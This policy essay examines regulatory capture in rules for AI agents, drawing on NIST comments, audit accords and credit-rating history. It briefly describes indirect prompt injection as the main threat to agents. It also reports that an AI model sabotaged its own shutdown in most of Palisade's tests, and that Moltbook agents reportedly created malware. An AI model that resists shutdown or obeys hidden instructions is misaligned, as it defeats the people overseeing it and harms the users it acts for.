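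*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites other NIST work on agents: a February concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, a March report on monitoring AI systems in use, and an AI agent standards initiative. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), a May report for NIST, says commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

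The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, and its list of high-risk purposes is easier to apply to a hiring tool than to a general assistant that both books flights and sorts job applications. The Commission can consider autonomy and access to tools when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. That decision affects the duties of the model's developer but doesn't determine who must supervise a particular agent.

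Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, made up of the regulators for competition and consumer protection, finance, communications and privacy, called for views on agentic AI in autumn 2025. CCIA (2026) cites its own response to that call in comments to NIST. Firms so far face few binding duties written specifically for agents, but broader laws, such as California's privacy rules, still apply.

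### Where firms and critics agree

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count over 80 substantive comments to NIST in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute guide to the filings. The table below compares the positions of Anthropic (2026) and other companies with those of trade associations and of research and advocacy groups. One of these groups is the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. Mallah (2026) wrote its comment, *NIST RFI Response*. The positions of the remaining companies and groups come from Wallsten and Oh Lam's summaries.

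| Question | Companies | Trade associations | Research and advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Anthropic: keep it where useful, but rely more on reviewing plans and flagging irreversible steps. Docusign, Intuit, Okta and ServiceNow: approval for consequential actions | CCIA: approval for consequential or irreversible actions only | Mallah: approval for all irreversible or outward-facing actions |
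| Permissions and identity | Anthropic: the least access the task needs. Okta: a digital identity for every agent. Cognition: a separate virtual machine for each agent's work | TechNet: voluntary identification that works across companies | Mallah: permissions that expire, and a way to verify who controls an agent |
| Logging | Anthropic: records of what an agent did and why | TechNet: logs for audits and investigations. CCIA: logs of reasoning and actions | Mallah: tamper-evident logs that users can read. Partnership on AI: logging standards are immature |
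| Power to stop | Anthropic: make agents easy to interrupt | TechNet: kill switches. CCIA: clear authority to halt | Mallah: monitors that can shut an agent down without waiting for a person |
| Liability | Anthropic: no proposal | TechNet: responsibility follows control. CCIA: look to existing law first | Mallah: developers, deployers and users are liable |
| Voluntary or binding | Anthropic: "Facilitation over prescription". Amazon and Microsoft: extend existing NIST frameworks | Both: guidance that sets outcomes and leaves methods open | Mallah: compulsory incident reports and minimum standards for federal purchases |

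The companies are frank about their products' limits. Most commenters ranked indirect prompt injection as the main threat, in which an agent reads and follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or email. Two think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Foundation for American Innovation, cited attacks that beat existing defences more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, which sells a browsing agent, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026), which the leading developers support, both want fixed controls outside the model, so that a deceived agent still can't access anything beyond its permissions.

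Anthropic also asked NIST to pay attention to failures that current definitions leave out. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both. The agent deletes every message that fits either. Nobody attacked the agent, and it had permission to delete mail. The standard federal definition of a security incident refers to events "without lawful authority", so it arguably doesn't cover the loss. Microsoft raised the same gap. A company that only wanted to hide its agents' mistakes would not have pointed out this gap. Anthropic added that NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk in the first draft but not in the final version. The two versions don't show who wanted the change.

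Other firms' support for limits is easier to explain commercially. Okta sells identity management, and Docusign, which warned of an agent renewing a $1 million contract with no human checkpoint, sells software for signing contracts. Their advice may be good, but it is weak evidence that firms will accept limits that cost them money.

Mallah disagrees with the companies most sharply about whether a power to stop agents will work in practice. He argues that an organisation that hands its work to agents may keep the authority to shut them down but lose the staff who could notice a failure or do the work by hand. That argument is stronger than one of the figures he cites, Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 tests. In those tests, Palisade had not told the model to allow the shutdown. When it did, the number fell to 7. That is still too many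 failures for an emergency control, which is a good reason to put the switch outside the model.

### Who holds the tests and the logs

Laffont and Tirole argued that an industry's influence grows with the information that only it has. If they are right, regulators will come to rely on developers' own tests and logs when they write rules for agents. Every action an agent takes passes through the software that runs it, so the companies that supply and operate that software have the best record of what agents do and how people supervise them.

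Anthropic has published some of its findings on how people use its coding agent. Experienced users let it act without asking about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic concludes that oversight has moved to a later stage, and that designers should make agents easier to interrupt before adding more permission prompts. That conclusion may be right, but it also suits a company that sells autonomous agents. The figures count interruptions, not how many errors users caught or missed. Another company or a regulator would need similar logs to measure that.

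Anthropic has also proposed reducing this dependence by having other developers publish comparable data and NIST support shared tests. NIST's AI centre has tested several Claude models before release, but under a voluntary agreement, so Anthropic could end the access. The prediction would be wrong if regulators based their main requirements on tests they ran themselves, or on logs they could compel companies to hand over, particularly where the results contradicted the developers' figures.

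### Approval in name only

A firm that must obtain human approval has a reason to seek the least demanding form of approval that satisfies the rule, and few outsiders follow the drafting of the definition. One would therefore expect rules on agents to accept a click as approval. The speed of agents makes this more likely. If an agent takes 300 actions in a session and its user has ten minutes to supervise it, approving every action leaves two seconds for each. If only five of the actions are irreversible and the user approves only those, each can get two minutes. Anthropic uses the term "consent fatigue" for the problem with requiring approval of every action, which is that people click through the prompts without checking them.

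This is a sound reason to require approval only for consequential actions. But someone must decide which actions count as consequential, and harm can come from a series of steps that each look harmless. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters it is allowed to read. No single step would obviously call for approval. If developers classify the actions themselves, the rule will have the same weakness as Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which lets makers decide whether their own systems are high-risk.

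The unapproved actions also matter because there are so many of them. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. If those figures applied to each action and errors were independent, an agent would make at least one mistake in 26% of 300-action sessions at the bottom of that range and in 0.3% at the top.

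A regulator could disprove the prediction by defining approval by its results. For example, it could require firms to test approvers with planted errors, or fine a firm whose staff approve everything. California's requirement that reviewers analyse the output is a partial counterexample, but it is untested.

### Voluntary standards and the argument from expertise

Industry tends to do best in technical forums that few outsiders attend. The third prediction is therefore that lawmakers will leave the details of limits on agents to voluntary standards. Anthropic prefers industry-led bodies to formal standards organisations because, it says, they work faster, and it suggests that the government take observer or advisory roles in them. Its example is the Model Context Protocol, a method for connecting agents to outside tools. Anthropic released it in late 2024, and other companies adopted it within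 months. About a year after the release, Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software.

The example is weaker evidence about oversight standards than it seems. Companies adopt a connection standard quickly because each gains when its product works with the others. But a standard that makes an agent pause or stop slows down the firm that follows it, and rivals may gain by ignoring it.

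Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. Courts may treat them as the measure of reasonable care, government buyers may require them, and insurers may ask about them. So a strict NIST standard could gain force without a new law, while a lax one could help a careless company defend itself in court.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety work itself against oversight. In Tran and colleagues' summary, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A developer that presents its own evaluations as the proper test of safety influences what regulators look for, and can then argue that a law would interfere with better methods.

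Anthropic's filing partly fits this description. The company argues that plan review, and models that ask questions when they are unsure, are a better direction for oversight than approving each step, and it asks the government not to mandate designs. But an engineer who sincerely believed in those methods would write much the same. Yew and Judge explain how a safety claim can serve a company's interests. To show capture, one would also need evidence that the public lost a rule because officials accepted such a claim.

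CCIA gives the usual reply that good practice requires consulting the people who design and operate these systems. Regulators would probably need their help, since the technology changes quickly and companies hold much of the knowledge about how agents fail. But officials can use engineers' knowledge without letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST could ask Anthropic how often users miss an agent's errors, and lawmakers could decide how many errors to allow.

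NIST's voluntary guidance is poor evidence for the prediction because the agency does not write binding rules for AI companies. The evidence would be better if a legislature considered measurable duties for agents and then referred the matter to an industry body. If a legislature instead wrote such duties into law over the objections of large developers, the prediction would be wrong.

### Auditors hired by the firms they audit

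On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

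OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, after the deadline for hiring auditors.

An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid findings that would anger the client. There are only six clients under the accord, so an audit firm that specialised in this work could lose much of its income by losing one. Capture theory therefore predicts lenient audits. Auditors could show otherwise by publishing serious criticisms and keeping their contracts, or by reaching the same conclusions as government testers who examined the same systems.

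Credit rating agencies have worked under a similar arrangement for half a century. They grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will not repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the organisations that issue the bonds. Moody's switched first, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares its ratings with those of Standard & Poor's, which switched in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase came in bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

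This is good evidence that who pays affects the result. The best-known failure of ratings is harder to interpret. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. But the agencies also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and many investors wanted high ratings because regulations favoured highly rated bonds. Ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better, although the agencies were paid for them in the same way.

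The record supports the prediction that AI auditors will lean toward their clients, but it doesn't establish how far. They may lean further than credit rating agencies did, because defaults eventually expose a bad bond rating, while an AI system that passes a lax audit may run for years before a rare failure reveals the problem. But companies may também press their auditors less hard than bond issuers pressed rating agencies. Issuers shopped for good ratings partly because regulations made them valuable, and a favourable audit under a voluntary accord is worth less. That would change if the White House made the accord binding and let the companies choose their auditors.

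Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the problem a loophole and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" That is the right question, though Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who may audit.

### Incidents and divisions among firms

Pepper Culpepper's theory implies that firms will have less influence over rules on agents after a failure that the public notices and understands. Agents may well cause such failures, because they act on other people's accounts, money and websites. But observers can disagree about what an incident shows. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to invent a religion. According to Mallah, they also hired people and created new malware. He treats the episode as evidence that groups of agents can behave in ways no designer intended. CCIA replied that the coverage overstated the agents'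 capabilities, and that the real lessons concerned security flaws such as exposed access keys.

Attention also fades, as it did after Knight Capital's losses, so the prediction needs a time limit. It would fail if an agent caused widely reported harm and no stricter rule followed within about two years, or if the new rule used the industry's preferred wording.

Firms should also have less influence when they oppose each other, because officials then hear from well-informed people on both sides. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that this makes capture hard in the market for agents. The companies that wrote to NIST sell different products, including models, cloud computing, identity systems and monitoring tools, and no single firm could dictate the whole framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam see a greater danger in the standard, because the company whose design NIST adopts for agent identity would gain a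 lasting advantage. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance designed around the largest providers could shut out small ones.

Firms disagree, for example, about how agents should be identified. Anthropic accepts that agents should identify themselves to websites, but it fears that companies controlling internet infrastructure would use the information to block agents or charge them for access. TechNet likewise opposes "pay to play" schemes. Officials can check these claims against those of the companies that sell identity systems.

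On other questions the firms have similar interests. A model developer and a cloud provider may disagree about identity standards while both prefer to avoid lawsuits and binding duties. Capture theory therefore predicts stricter rules on identity and permissions than on liability. It would be evidence against this prediction if large developers divided over liability and some of them asked for it. Anthropic came close to asking for it in its 2024 proposal on shared liability.

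### Which safeguards address which mechanism

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. No single measure addresses every route to capture. The table lists these and other proposals with the route each addresses.

| Safeguard | Mechanism it addresses | Weak point |
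|---|---|---|
| Government testers with guaranteed access | Dependence on firms' information | Companies can hire the testers away |
| Compulsory incident reports | Withheld information, low public attention | Firms may decide that an event doesn't count |
| Independent funding for researchers and advocates | Unequal resources, influence on research | Whoever controls the fund may favour one side |
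| Planted errors to test approvers | Approval in name only | People may take more care when they expect a test |
| Public drafts and comments in standards bodies | Quiet decisions among specialists | Few outsiders have time to read them |
| Limits on moving between regulator and industry | Shared outlook, hopes of a future job | Agencies may struggle to recruit experts |
| A third party that assigns and pays auditors | Auditors' dependence on clients | Firms can lobby the third party |
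| Liability for harm | Weak or captured regulators | It works mostly after the harm, and firms can seek exemptions |

Unusually good evidence supports changing who assigns and pays auditors. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues had auditors assigned to a random group of plants and paid at a fixed rate from a central fund. A second team rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered most. Rechecking an AI audit would also be harder than remeasuring a plant's emissions.

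Governments do not always adopt ideas that good evidence supports. In 2010, for example, Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain securities. The SEC completed the study but did not create the system.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that competing private bodies certify AI developers under government supervision. Developers that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers could try different methods, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would matter a great deal, because protection from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Competition did not prevent that problem in credit ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*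 (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings rose and became worse at predicting default as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from the other two.

Compulsory incident reports would address two mechanisms, since they would give regulators facts that companies now hold and could alert the public to failures it would otherwise never hear about. Mallah argues that voluntary reports will always be incomplete because companies have reasons to keep quiet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also proposes a technical system for reporting incidents and intervening while agents run. Either scheme would need to define incidents by the harm done. If companies had to report only unauthorised access, they would not have to report an agent that deleted the wrong emails with valid permission.
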